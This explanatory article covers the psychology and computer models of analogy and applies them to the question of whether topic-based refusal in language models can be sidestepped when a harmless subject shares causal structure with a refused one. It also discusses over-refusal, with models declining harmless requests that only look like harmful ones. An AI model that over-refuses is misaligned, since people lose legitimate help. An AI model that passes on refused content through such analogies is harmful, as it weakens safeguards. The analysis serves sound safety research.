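# Analogical transfer and the limits of topic-based refusal in language models

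## What does it mean for knowledge to carry over by analogy, and where does refusal come in?

Analogical transfer is the use of knowledge about one situation to understand another that works in the same way, or to solve a problem in it. Teachers rely on it when they explain electric current by comparing it to water flowing through pipes. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, and computer scientists now study it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It matters for AI safety because developers train these models to decline some requests, often based on their subject. If two subjects work in the same way, a model that declines to discuss one might still convey part of the same knowledge while discussing the other.

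### The fortress and the tumour

The standard example comes from Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), a set of psychology experiments at the University of Michigan. Participants had to solve a medical problem devised earlier by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. A doctor has rays that can destroy it, but at the intensity required they also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. Weaker rays harm neither. How can the doctor destroy the tumour without destroying the healthy tissue?

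Some participants had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, all of them mined. Small groups of men can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines, destroying the army and the neighbouring villages. The general needs the whole army to take the fortress, so he splits it into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them all reach the fortress at the same time.

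The doctor can do the same by aiming several weak rays from different directions. Each ray passes harmlessly through the tissue in its path, and the rays' effects add up where they meet.

| Role | Fortress story | Tumour problem |
|---|---|---|
| Thing to overcome | Fortress | Tumour |
| Person with the goal | General | Doctor |
| Force available | Army | Rays |
| Obstacle | The whole army on one road sets off the mines | A strong ray on one path destroys healthy tissue |
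| Solution | Small groups on many roads, arriving together | Weak rays from many directions, meeting at the tumour |

The two texts share almost no vocabulary, so a program that sorted them by their words would put one under war and the other under medicine. But they have the same kind of goal and the same kind of obstacle, and their solutions work for the same reason. Both cases illustrate the principle that many weak, converging forces can be used where a strong force along a single path would do damage. Psychologists call an abstract structure of this kind a schema once somebody has stored it apart from the cases it came from.

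*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) supplied much of the vocabulary that the field still uses. The familiar situation that an analogy draws on is the base, and the new situation is the target. In the experiments, the fortress is the base and the tumour is the target. The labels depend on each situation's role in the analogy, so they would be reversed for someone who used knowledge of treating tumours to work out how to capture a fortress.

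Surface similarity is likeness in objects, attributes, setting or vocabulary, while relational similarity is likeness in how the parts of two situations relate, above all in what causes what. Gentner distinguishes attributes from relations by counting the things involved. "Yellow" is an attribute because it describes one thing, the sun, and "revolves around" is a relation because it connects two, a planet and the sun. Causes link whole relations to one another (the sun's attraction makes the planet revolve), and these links matter most in Gentner's theory of how people match two situations.

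This gives three kinds of comparison, which Gentner illustrates with the solar system. Another star system with planets orbiting a medium-sized yellow star is literally similar to ours, because both surface features and relations match. Comparing a hydrogen atom to the solar system is an analogy, because the electron goes round the nucleus as a planet goes round the sun, but the nucleus need not look like the sun. This picture of the atom is long out of date, but it still works as an example. A sunflower only looks like the sun, so that comparison is one of mere appearance. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, restate these categories for language-model researchers and stress that the differences are a matter of degree. The comparison between the fortress and the tumour is far towards the analogy end.

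Even so, the two problems differ enough that anyone who copied the story line by line would get stuck. Gick and Holyoak list the differences. The tumour problem mentions no roads, so the solver has to realise without being told that rays can enter the body from several sides. A general can order an army to divide, but a ray can't be divided that way, so the doctor may need several machines. The mines would also destroy the army, among other things, whereas the rays do the destroying themselves.

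An analogy suggests candidate inferences, which are statements about the target that someone reaches by completing the structure the two situations share. These inferences may be false. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, compare the atmosphere to a bathtub. A bath keeps filling as long as more water runs in than drains out, and a person can correctly infer that carbon dioxide keeps building up as long as emissions exceed removal. But the level in a bath also responds quickly when someone turns the tap, while the atmosphere takes decades to respond to a change in emissions. A person who inferred that the atmosphere responds just as quickly would be badly wrong about climate policy.

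### How refusal training works

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further to make it useful and safe. Refusal training is the part of this later training that teaches the model to decline some requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the simplest version. Developers assemble a large set of requests, each paired with the answer they want the model to give. Most are ordinary requests with ordinary answers, but a smaller number are harmful requests paired with refusals. For each example, the training procedure calculates how probable the model makes each successive piece of the desired answer, given the request and the pieces before it, and then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the whole answer more probable. The model learns to imitate refusals in the same way as other answers, so refusing needs no separate mechanism.

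Developers commonly add a training stage in which the model learns from people's ratings of its outputs. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this technique as well established but dependent on feedback that can be inconsistent or flawed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes the traditional outcome as a binary decision in which the model should comply in full with a safe request and refuse an unsafe one.

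After such training, a model also declines new requests that resemble the harmful examples. The examples leave open which kind of resemblance matters, because they mark which requests to decline without, by themselves, establishing why.

Suppose a developer wants to stop people from capturing the fortress, and trains a model on refused requests that all concern fortresses and sieges. The model might learn to refuse by topic, declining any request that mentions fortresses. It would then turn away both the general and a child doing homework on medieval castles. It might instead learn to refuse by purpose, declining when the person seems to want the fortress captured. It would then answer the child, but also a general posing as a child. Or it might learn to refuse by consequence, declining when the answer would make a reader better able to capture the fortress, regardless of who asks or how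 they word the request. This last rule is probably closest to what the developer wanted, but it is also the hardest to learn because the model must predict what a stranger could do with an answer.

All three rules can fit the same training examples and lead to different responses only on new requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, uses the term goal misgeneralisation for a training failure of this general kind, in which a system learns a goal that is consistent with its training data but generalises incorrectly. A model that learned "fortresses" when its developer meant "captured fortresses" would be a simple example.

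Topic-based refusal is refusal that depends more on the subject of a request than on its purpose or on what the answer would enable. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, argue that safety training usually teaches models to refuse by topic, while the organisations that deploy them need narrower rules. In their example, a civics tutor may have to refuse to write targeted political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. To teach and test such rules, they generate pairs of requests that share a subject and differ only in intent. This separates topic from purpose, but it doesn't separate either from what the answer would enable.

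### Where topic misleads

A rule such as "never answer questions about this field" is easy to state, and a developer can check whether the model follows it. But much sensitive knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Bengio and colleagues give the example of coding, a commercially valuable skill that could also be used to attack someone else's computer. Yuan and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates for people who write refusal policies, who can either block a whole field, to the detriment of everyone who works in it honestly, or leave it open and risk giving out dangerous detail.

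Drawing the line badly can lead to over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A standard test, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), contains 250 plainly safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. One is about where to buy a can of coke, and the collection also contrasts killing a person with killing a Python process, which means stopping a running program. In Gentner's terms these are mere appearance matches, because the safe and unsafe questions are alike only on the surface. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the error to harmless phrases in harmful training requests, which the model learns to treat as cues for refusing.

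Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a request that resembles a forbidden subject only on the surface. The opposite error would be to allow an explanation that has the same causal structure as the forbidden subject but almost no surface resemblance to it, which makes the match hard to detect.

### The chain of conditions

In the earlier example of the fortress developer, the model declines to talk about sieges. When somebody asks how doctors can treat a deep tumour without burning the tissue around it, the model properly explains converging rays. But it has not told that person how to take a fortress unless several other conditions also hold.

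1. **The harmless explanation shares the relations that matter.** Convergence carries over from tumours to fortresses. Most of what a radiotherapist knows does not, and two subjects can be alike in many respects and differ in the one on which the harm depends.
2. **Someone notices.** Either the person recalls the tumour explanation when faced with the fortress, which psychologists call retrieval, or both are already in view and the person only has to see that one bears on the other. For a language model, Petersen and colleagues suggest, memory means the training data and sometimes a store of documents that it can query. Noticing the relevance of something already in the prompt, the text that the model is working from, is easier than retrieving it. Experimenters can remove most of this step with a hint condition, in which they tell participants that an earlier story may help. Without a hint,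 people often miss the connection.
3. **The mapping is right.** Mapping means lining up the parts of base and target by their roles. Rays go with soldiers, and tissue does not.
4. **Somebody supplies the missing details of the target.** An account of tumour treatment contains nothing about mines, or about how large a group can pass over them, or how to make columns on different roads arrive at the same moment.
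5. **No safeguard responds.** A model's own refusals are only one layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes others: filters on what goes into a model and what comes out, and monitoring of users for signs of malicious use. It calls the use of several independent layers defence-in-depth, so that if one fails the rest remain.

The concern holds only if all five conditions hold. As an invented example, if each condition held independently 80% of the time, all five would hold about a third of the time. But a person expert enough to notice the likeness is probably also good at the mapping and already has many of the details, so for experts the later conditions are more likely to hold than this calculation implies.

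Either the user or the model may do each step. If the user does everything after the tumour explanation, no text about fortresses appears, and an output filter has nothing suspicious to inspect. But the user must then notice the likeness unaided and supply all the knowledge of roads and mines, and somebody who can do that may not have needed the explanation. If the model does the noticing and the mapping, it can perhaps also fill in the details from its training data. However, the resulting text is explicitly about capturing a fortress, so both the model's refusal training and any filter have a fair chance of catching it. The arrangement that is hardest to police therefore also appears to require the most knowledge and skill from the user.

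Even if the chain is unbroken, how much harm follows depends on uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model compared with other available sources. If every public library has a good book on sieges, the tumour explanation gives almost no uplift.

All of this is inference from the psychology of analogy to the safety of language models. As of December 2026, no public experiment appears to vary surface and relational similarity separately in a safety setting. Researchers have studied several steps in this inference individually, mostly for other reasons.

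### Transfer and disclosure

The concern about analogy differs from a simpler one, that a model might state withheld facts in other words. Suppose the model wrote out the general's plan in full but called the fortress a cake and the soldiers ants. This disguise would change the wording but not the content, so a reader with the list of substitutions could recover every fact about the fortress. Safeguards do have trouble with such disguises, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists rephrased requests among their known weaknesses.

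The doctor's explanation, by contrast, is true of tumours and worth knowing for its own sake, and it contains no facts about any fortress. Anything the reader infers from it about fortresses is a candidate inference, which still needs checking against the actual roads and mines. In practice, we can distinguish disclosure from transfer by where the facts about the target come from. The model has disclosed those facts if its answer contains them, in whatever vocabulary. In transfer, the answer contains only the shared structure, and the facts have to come from somewhere else.

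## How does a mind or a program map one situation onto another?

To apply a lesson about tumours to fortresses, a person has to work out which things in the two situations correspond. Rays correspond to soldiers, but a ray is no more like a soldier than like a road, so comparing the things one at a time won't produce that match. According to Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory, people find it by comparing roles, and two things correspond if they stand in the same relations to other things that also correspond.

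That sounds circular, and the theory needs rules to be workable. In *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989) turned the rules into a computer program and demonstrated it on a small physics example with two set-ups. In the first, a pipe connects a beaker of water to a narrower vial, and water flows into the vial because the pressure is higher in the beaker. In the second, a metal bar connects hot coffee to an ice cube, and heat flows along the bar. A student who understands the water but not the heat is told that heat is like water, and has to make sense of the comparison.

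### The rules of a match

One-to-one correspondence means that each thing in the base matches at most one thing in the target, and vice versa. Water can correspond to heat or to coffee, but not to both. Coffee is tempting because it is also a liquid with a flat top.

Parallel connectivity means that if two relations correspond, the things they relate must correspond too, in the same order. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, write it as a formula, in which Map gives the counterpart of whatever stands in the brackets:

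Map(R(x₁, x₂)) = R′(y₁, y₂) ⇒ Map(x₁) = y₁ and Map(x₂) = y₂

Water flows from a beaker to a vial through a pipe, and heat flows from coffee to an ice cube through a bar. Matching the two flows determines the other matches: the beaker with the coffee, the vial with the ice cube, the pipe with the bar, and the water with the heat. Gentner's *Analogical Reasoning, Psychology of* gives a simpler example, in which Lassie rescued Timmy and Timmy rescued Fluffy. Timmy in the first event can be matched with Timmy in the second, because he is the same person, or with Fluffy, because both needed rescuing. People seem to consider both matches before settling on one.

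These two rules still allow several matches. The beaker is wider than the vial and the coffee is hotter than the ice cube, so "wider" could be matched with "hotter". The third principle, systematicity, is a preference for relations that belong to a connected system over relations that stand alone. Gentner uses the term "higher-order relations" for links between relations, such as causation. The difference in pressure causes the water to flow, but the difference in width causes nothing in this description, so the student should keep the pressure and drop the width. Similarly, people who compare the atom to the solar system conclude that the nucleus is heavier than the electron, but not that it is hotter, because the sun's mass helps explain why planets go round it and its temperature doesn't.

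Gentner meant these rules to depend only on the form of a description, not its subject matter. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) argue that one-to-one matching and systematicity hold across tasks as different as visual perception and changing one's concepts. If that is right, a topic-based refusal rule presumably sorts requests largely by features that a mapping discards, though the psychologists did not test this.

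### What the program does

The Structure-Mapping Engine takes two descriptions, a base and a target, each written as a list of objects and relations. It first finds local matches by matching each relation in the base with relations of the same name in the target, then pairing the things that fill the same slots. Many of these pairings conflict. In the heat example, the program produces 14 pairings, including both water with heat and water with coffee.

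Requiring relations to be identical prevents many meaningless pairings. When Falkenhainer and colleagues let any relation match any other, the number of pairings the program made rose to 74. Its output then included the claim that the liquidity of the coffee was greater than the diameter of the ice cube.

Next, the program combines the local matches into the largest groups that satisfy both the one-to-one rule and parallel connectivity. The heat example yields three groups. The first matches pressure with temperature and the flow of water with the flow of heat, the second matches width with temperature, and the third matches water with coffee because both are liquid and flat on top.

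The program then draws candidate inferences. It searches the base for statements that connect to a group but have no counterpart in the target, and copies them into the target with the names changed. The description of the water includes the statement that the pressure difference causes the flow. The description of the heat includes a temperature difference and a flow, but no statement linking them. So the program adds that the temperature difference causes the flow of heat, which happens to be true. The other two groups yield no inferences.

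The program then scores the groups. Each match receives some initial support and passes 80% of its total down to the matches between the things it relates. Support from several sources adds up, to a maximum of 1. The pairing of beaker with coffee scores 0.93 because several matched relations involve it, while the pairing of pipe with bar scores 0.63 from the flow relation alone. The match scores add up to 6.99 for the group with the causal inference, 3.94 for the group based on width and 2.44 for the group that pairs the two liquids. This simple local rule favours deep systems of relations without anyone having to specify which facts are important. But the score measures only fit, and the program has no other information about water or heat, so a false inference could score just as well.

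### Karla and Zerdia

*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) gives a longer example. Karla, an old hawk, sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. He shoots at her and misses. Karla realises that he needs feathers and offers him some of hers. The grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again and shoots deer instead.

In the other story, the small country of Zerdia has learned to build the world's smartest computer. Its neighbour Gagrach attacks with missiles but aims them badly. Zerdia realises that Gagrach wants its computers and offers to sell it some. Gagrach is delighted and promises not to attack again.

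Slightly simplified, the relations that Falkenhainer and colleagues gave to the program look like this:

| Karla | Zerdia |
|---|---|
| causes(arrows lack feathers, attack fails) | causes(missiles lack computers, attack fails) |
| then(attack fails, Karla realises hunter wants feathers) | then(attack fails, Zerdia realises Gagrach wants computers) |
| causes(Karla realises this, Karla offers feathers) | causes(Zerdia realises this, Zerdia offers computers) |
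| causes(Karla offers feathers, hunter obtains them) | causes(Zerdia offers computers, Gagrach obtains them) |
| causes(hunter obtains feathers, hunter is pleased) | causes(Gagrach obtains computers, Gagrach is pleased) |
| causes(hunter is pleased, hunter promises peace) | causes(Gagrach is pleased, Gagrach promises peace) |

Karla corresponds to Zerdia, the hunter to Gagrach, the feathers to the computers, and the bow to the missiles. The mapping leaves out the fact that Karla is a bird because no causal link in the story depends on it.

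Both stories include the promise, but suppose a reader stops reading the Zerdia story just before it. The first five rows still match. In the sixth, the reader knows that Gagrach is pleased but not what follows. Completing the pattern from the hawk story gives the candidate inference causes(Gagrach is pleased, Gagrach promises peace), which the shortened Zerdia story doesn't state.

Gentner and colleagues also wrote a story that resembles Karla's only on the surface. An eagle gives a sportsman some tail feathers in return for a promise never to attack eagles, and he later kills her with a bolt that has those feathers on it. The characters are much closer to the original's, but the causal structure is different. The program scored the country story at 23.5 and the eagle story at 17.0. People who rated how well conclusions from one story would hold in the other gave the country story 4.4 out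 of 5 and the eagle story 2.4. In all nine sets of stories that the researchers encoded, both the program and the readers rated the analogy higher than the lookalike. When Falkenhainer and colleagues had the program count only attributes and simple relations, the eagle story scored higher, 7.7 to 6.4. People also recalled the lookalikes most readily in a memory experiment.

This is decent evidence that people judge analogies by shared causes, but weaker evidence, as Gentner and colleagues accept, that they do so by the program's method. Before the program started, somebody had already written both stories in matching terms. The hunter taking feathers matches Gagrach buying computers because the encoding reduces both to obtaining. The encoders also added that the missiles missed for lack of computers, which is not quite explicit in the Zerdia story. *The computational modeling of analogy making*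 (2023) reports a similar objection from Chalmers, French and Hofstadter, who wanted models of analogy to build their own representations as well as match them. Falkenhainer and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using one vocabulary for all their stories and by testing descriptions that other programs had generated.

For people, too, much of the difficulty may lie in how they represent each situation before they start mapping. A reader who thinks of the mines around a fortress as explosives and the healthy tissue around a tumor as anatomy will see no similarity to map, but most of the mapping is done once the reader sees both as reasons not to send all the soldiers, or all the radiation, along one path.

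### Does the goal come first?

Keith Holyoak, who ran the fortress experiments with Gick, proposed a pragmatic theory of analogy in 1985. He started from the fact that people usually draw analogies for a purpose, and proposed that this purpose determines what they carry over. An archer who reads about Karla might learn that arrows need feathers, while a foreign minister might learn that one can buy off an attacker. Under structure-mapping theory, by contrast, both readers would compute the same mapping if they represented the stories in the same way, and only then pick out what they could use.

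Falkenhainer and colleagues objected that people also understand analogies when they have no problem to solve, and that some analogies lead to conclusions unrelated to the purpose at hand. A theory that requires relevance to a purpose can't explain these cases. They also pointed out, fairly, that published accounts of the pragmatic approach described only two running examples, against more than 40 for their own competing program, but this complaint soon became outdated.

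In the same year Holyoak and Paul Thagard published ACME, a program that combines goals with structure. It uses constraint satisfaction, weighing several pressures at once instead of applying strict rules in sequence. Each possible pairing is a node in a network. Compatible pairings strengthen each other, and competing ones weaken each other. Similarity of meaning and relevance to the goal also strengthen some pairings. The program updates the whole network repeatedly until it settles. Gentner and colleagues credit ACME with bringing the three kinds of pressure together, but note that it doesn't guarantee a consistent mapping.

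The two programs can therefore give different results for a case that Falkenhainer and colleagues discuss, a comparison between baseball's two leagues as they then were. In one league the pitcher also batted, and in the other a designated hitter batted for him. ACME could in principle match the first league's pitcher to both the pitcher and the designated hitter in the second, because it treats one-to-one matching as a strong pressure that other pressures can outweigh. The Structure-Mapping Engine would produce two separate analogies, one for defence and one for offence.

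The theories also differ over when a person's goals affect the analogy. Spellman and Holyoak (1996) identify this as the clearest contrast between them, and found that when an analogy allows two mappings, people choose the one whose inferences suit their goal. This result favours Holyoak's theory, but not decisively, because a structure-mapping process could produce both mappings and then use the goal to choose between them. Gentner's encyclopedia article treats the timing as an open question.

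Causes that prevent an effect are more awkward for structure-mapping. *Outsourcing the Inference Evaluation in Causal Analogies* (Colhoun and Gentner, 2009) describes experiments in which Lee and Holyoak found that people's confidence in an inference did not always rise with how similar they judged the two cases to be. Suppose a barn with old wiring and dry straw burned down despite having a sprinkler. A second barn with the same wiring and straw but no sprinkler is less like the first than one with a sprinkler would be, yet it is more likely to burn. Lee and Holyoak concluded that theories of analogy need to include causal reasoning. A defender of structure-mapping can reply that the mapping only produces the inference that the second barn will burn, and that the reader then judges how likely this is by thinking about that barn. That seems largely right, but it means that mapping is only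 part of what people do with an analogy.

The dispute probably matters less for refusals than for psychology, because the goal belongs to the reader whether it shapes the mapping or only selects from its results. A medical student and a general conducting a siege can read the same explanation of converging rays and take different things from it.

### How a mapping misleads

People sometimes match things that look alike instead of things that play the same role. In one experiment described in Gentner's article, participants saw a picture of a robot repairing a car and another of a man repairing a robot. When they were asked what in the second picture went with the first robot, many chose the robot, although the man was the one doing the repairing. Participants made more of these errors when they also had to count backwards.

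A correct alignment can still produce a false inference. In the fortress story, the general wants to keep his army safe, and the army corresponds to the rays. Transferring his motive wrongly implies that the doctor wants to protect the rays. Gentner and colleagues mention this flaw in the field's favourite example, and add that a later experiment that addressed it produced much the same results. Scientists have made more serious mistakes with analogies. *The Structure of Analogical Models in Science* (Gentner, 1980) contrasts a helpful analogy, between light and water waves, with a misleading one, between chemical processes and processes of life such as putrefaction.

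Systematicity rules out many bad inferences before anyone considers them. Gentner and Smith note that nobody who hears the atmosphere compared to a bathtub wonders whether to add bubble bath, because bubble bath has no connection to the balance between inflow and outflow. The remaining inferences need checking for consistency with the rest of the mapping, truth in the target, and relevance to the reader's goal. People also accept an inference more readily if they can easily adapt it to the target. The importance of each test varies, and Gentner suggests that in politics, where people often dispute the facts, relevance to a goal may matter more than truth.

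The inference that Gagrach will promise peace once it has its computers is consistent with the mapping and certainly relevant to Zerdia's government, but the promise might be worthless. Gentner and colleagues wrote another version in which Gagrach buys a supercomputer, promises never to attack, and then overwhelms Zerdia with missiles guided by Zerdian computers. To tell which version it was in, the government would need to know about Gagrach, which it could not learn by studying Karla.

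### What the mapping leaves out

The hunter's deer are the simplest example of the gap. Gentner and colleagues added them as a memory test and gave them no counterpart in the other stories. Suppose someone encodes the deer as a consequence of the promise and looks for the matching inference about Gagrach. They can infer that Gagrach goes off and attacks something else, but not what it attacks. In such cases the Structure-Mapping Engine inserts a placeholder that means, in effect, "whatever corresponds to the deer".

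Falkenhainer and colleagues describe a learning program called PHINEAS that had a theory of flowing water but none of heat, and had to explain why a hot horseshoe cools in water. By analogy it inferred a nearly complete theory of heat flow, with a placeholder for whatever corresponds to the pipe. It then used its existing knowledge of paths to infer that heat probably travels through contact or immersion. Sometimes nothing real corresponds to the placeholder. Physicists once assumed that light waves needed a medium, as other waves do, and called it the ether, but no such medium exists.

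Quantities are missing too. Gentner sets the law of gravity beside the law of electrical attraction, and the two have the same form:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²  and  F = k q₁q₂ / r²

Gravity and the electric force are both inversely proportional to the square of the distance r. But someone who knows the gravitational constant G and the mass m of every planet still doesn't know the electrical constant k or the charge q on an electron, which have to be measured.

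Suppose forces converge on a centre that needs a total force T, and each path can safely carry at most t. If the paths meet only at the centre, the number of paths n must satisfy n ≥ T/t. For example, with invented figures, if a tumour needs 60 units of radiation and the tissue on each path tolerates 10, the doctor needs at least six rays. If a fortress needs 6,000 men and each road will bear 200, the general needs at least 30 roads. The same formula applies to both problems, but the general has to work out the number of roads from his own figures.

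This probably greatly reduces the concern about refusals when a would-be besieger knows nothing about the fortress. The tumour explanation gives them the principle and at most a list of things to find out. The list has some value, since a person who knows that the capacity of each road matters can look for it. But a refusal rule about fortresses has a reasonable chance of covering the answers.

This limit matters much less for someone who already has the facts but lacks the idea. Participants in the tumour experiments were given all the facts they needed, but few thought of using converging rays without help. According to Gentner and colleagues, about 10% of people normally find this solution, compared with about 75% of those who had read the fortress story and received a hint that it might be relevant.

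However, the hard part of Duncker's problem is the idea, and participants only had to propose it. They did not have to choose the number of rays, set the strength of each or treat a patient. In most practical work, the general principle is in the textbooks, and the figures, materials and skill are harder to get. A harmless explanation would therefore make the most difference to a rather unusual person, one who knows the particulars of the target well but has missed the principle that connects them. Refusing to discuss fortresses does little to stop that person, who has no need to ask about them.

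## Why do people often miss an analogy they could use?

An explanation of tumour treatment can help someone capture a fortress only if they think of it, and in experiments people usually don't think of such analogies without a hint. In the usual summary of Gick and Holyoak's research, about 75% of people who have read the fortress story solve the tumour problem when given a hint, but only about 30% solve it without one. Pedone (2001) puts the figure with a hint nearer 80%.

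### The fortress experiments

These round numbers smooth over several small experiments. The 1980 results of Gick and Holyoak vary more than the summary suggests:

| Experiment | No useful story | Story, no hint | Story and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: thinking aloud | 0% | – | 100% |
| II: written booklet | 8% | – | 76% |
| IV: story memorised with two others | – | 20% | 92% |
| V: story memorised alone | 10% | 41% | 76% |
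| V: problem attempted before the story | 10% | 35% | 75% |

Some of the high figures slightly overstate people's success. All ten people who read the fortress story in the first experiment found the converging-rays solution, but three of them needed extra prompting from the experimenter. The 76% in the second experiment includes partial answers, and only 57% gave the complete solution.

The fourth experiment shows the effect of the hint most clearly. Participants memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones as a recall task. Gick and Holyoak then gave everyone the tumour problem, but told only some of them that one of the stories might help. Eleven of the 12 people with the hint solved it, compared with three of the 15 without it. Two of those three gave only part of the solution and said they hadn't thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one person in 15 noticed the connection.

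People can miss the analogy even when they remember the story. Gick and Holyoak divided the story into 43 statements, and the two groups recalled almost the same number, about 32 with the hint and 34 without. All 27 participants remembered that many roads led out from the fortress like the spokes of a wheel, the detail that suggests sending rays in from many sides. Most of the group without the hint still didn't use that detail.

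The evidence is mixed on whether people are more likely to use an analogy if they are already stuck on a problem when they come across it. In the fifth experiment, some participants spent ten minutes on the tumour problem before they read about the general, and they did no better than those who read the story first. Christensen and Schunn (2005), using different puzzles, found that participants did use analogous cues that turned up after they had failed to solve a problem, without anyone telling them to, and did better than they usually did after irrelevant tasks. The question matters here because a person with a stalled project who comes across a helpful explanation is closer to the worry about refusals than a student who reads a story and then gets a puzzle.

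Even 30% probably overstates how many people notice the analogy. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, point out that about 10% would have solved the problem without the story, which leaves about 20% who used it. These people also met the story and the problem one after the other in a single session, so they might have guessed that the two were connected. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) removed that clue in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*. Their participants read two stories with converging solutions, then spent half an hour on a questionnaire for an unrelated study before they saw the tumour problem. About 10% solved it without a hint, no more than would be expected of people who had read no stories. After a week's delay, 6 or 7% solved it.

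The hint also became less effective with time. In total, 65% of participants in the half-hour groups found the solution either before or after the hint, compared with 42% in the one-week groups.

Bauernschmidt's replication, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that people with a hint did significantly better. But the hint in these experiments is very helpful, because it tells people that the answer lies in something they have just read, and with only three stories they can try each one. Gick and Holyoak accept that this would be impractical in ordinary life, where almost anything in memory might be useful. A besieger who suspects that some other field has already solved the problem knows much less than a participant with a hint, so the 75% figure is probably a poor guide to the besieger's chances. It is a better guide to how people do when somebody else points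 out the right comparison.

Even people who use a story can learn too little from it or draw the wrong solution. In one version, the general splits his army up to put on an impressive parade for a dictator. This story has the same solution but a different problem, and only 49% of readers found the converging rays, despite the hint. In another version, he tunnels under the mines. After reading it, 80% suggested cutting or tunnelling through to the tumour, compared with half of the people who had read no story, although the problem states that the doctor can't operate. Readers of the original story also proposed fewer alternatives, 1.17 on average compared with 2.12 for people without a story.

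### What comes to mind is what looks alike

The tumour experiments use only one problem, and it is hard to tell from them whether people never recalled the story or recalled it and saw no use for it. Gentner and colleagues, who wrote the stories about Karla the hawk, dealt with both difficulties by using many stories and asking people only what came to mind.

In the first experiment, 30 MIT students read 32 stories. About a week later they read 18 new stories, each resembling a different one of the old stories, and wrote down any old story they were reminded of. Two judges scored the answers without knowing which kind of resemblance each pair of stories had. The students then rated each pair for soundness, meaning how well a reader could draw conclusions about one story from the other.

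Participants recalled 78% of the original stories when they read stories that resembled them on the surface, and 44% when they read analogous ones. They were mostly reminded of comparisons that they themselves thought weak, rating the surface matches 2.80 out of 5 for soundness and the analogies 4.40.

The later experiments added other kinds of match. For Karla's story, the full set looks like this:

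| New story | What it shares with Karla's | Recall, Exp. 1 | Recall, Exp. 2 | Recall, Exp. 3 | Soundness, Exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle gives feathers, sportsman promises peace | Characters, events and causes | – | 56% | 62% | 4.41 |
| Eagle gives feathers, sportsman shoots her | Characters and events | 78% | 53% | 52% | 2.70 |
| Zerdia sells computers, Gagrach promises peace | Events and causes | 44% | 12% | 7% | 4.16 |
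| Zerdia sells a computer, Gagrach attacks | Events | 25% | 9% | – | 2.58 |

(The percentages are averages over all the sets of stories, not only Karla's.)

In the second experiment, giving the new story similar characters raised recall by more than 40 percentage points, while giving it the same causes raised recall by only about three, a difference that could be due to chance. Judgments of soundness depended almost entirely on causes. Recall of analogies fell sharply between the first experiment and the second, possibly because the participants came from a different university or because more of the new stories had familiar characters. The ranking of the kinds of story by recall is much more dependable than the exact percentages.

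Overall similarity to the originals can't explain why the lookalikes were easier to recall than the analogies. Gentner and colleagues asked for similarity ratings from other people, who rated the analogies as more similar to the originals than the lookalikes were, 4.09 against 3.40.

A subtler objection is that familiar characters suggest familiar plots. A reader who sees two countries at war may think of the usual causes of wars, and might recall the earlier story because of those causes. For the third experiment, Gentner and colleagues therefore wrote stories that shared only their characters with the originals. In one original, a warlike neighbour overran two small countries. In its partner, two weak nations and a richer one nearby competed for tourists until a hurricane bankrupted them. Stories like this prompted recall only 17% of the time, but analogies did so even less often, at 7%.

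The remaining possibility was that people had never stored the causes, or had forgotten them within the week. Other researchers had found the same pattern of recall even with scrambled versions of the new stories, as one would expect if readers had kept only a superficial record. The fourth experiment asked people to choose between stories instead of recalling them. After a week, one group saw two new stories for each old one and had to pick the better match. Both had the right characters, but only one had the right causes. They chose correctly 82% of the time, so they must have remembered a good deal about what caused what. A second group had read the same old stories, but chose between two new stories with unfamiliar characters. They picked the analogy 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. They had presumably stored the causes too, but stories about computers and missiles did not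 remind them of a story about feathers.

### A cheap search and a careful comparison

Gentner and colleagues then built a computer model of a memory that behaves like this, called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen". Its second stage, the Structure-Mapping Engine, lines up two descriptions by their relations. Running it against everything a person remembers would take far too long, so a much cruder first stage reduces the candidates to a handful.

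The first stage works with content vectors. A content vector lists how often each concept occurs in a description and leaves out how the concepts connect, so "the hunter shot at the hawk" and "the hawk shot at the hunter" have the same one. To compare a new situation p with a remembered one m, the model multiplies their counts for each concept and adds up the results, an operation called the dot product:

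score = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

It forwards the memory with the highest score and any others that score within 10% of that. Suppose, with invented counts, that a person facing the tumour problem has two stories in memory, the fortress story and one about two doctors who disagree over whether a lump is a tumour or healthy tissue.

| Concept | Tumour problem | Fortress story | Two doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
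| doctor | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| tumour | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| healthy tissue | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| soldiers | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| roads | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| destroys | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| causes | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The fortress story scores 2×2 + 2×3 = 10, and the story of the two doctors scores 1×2 + 2×2 + 2×2 + 2×1 = 12. The 10% margin excludes anything below 10.8, so the fortress story is dropped. The second stage would have ranked the fortress story higher, but it receives only the story about the doctors, which has no bearing on the problem.

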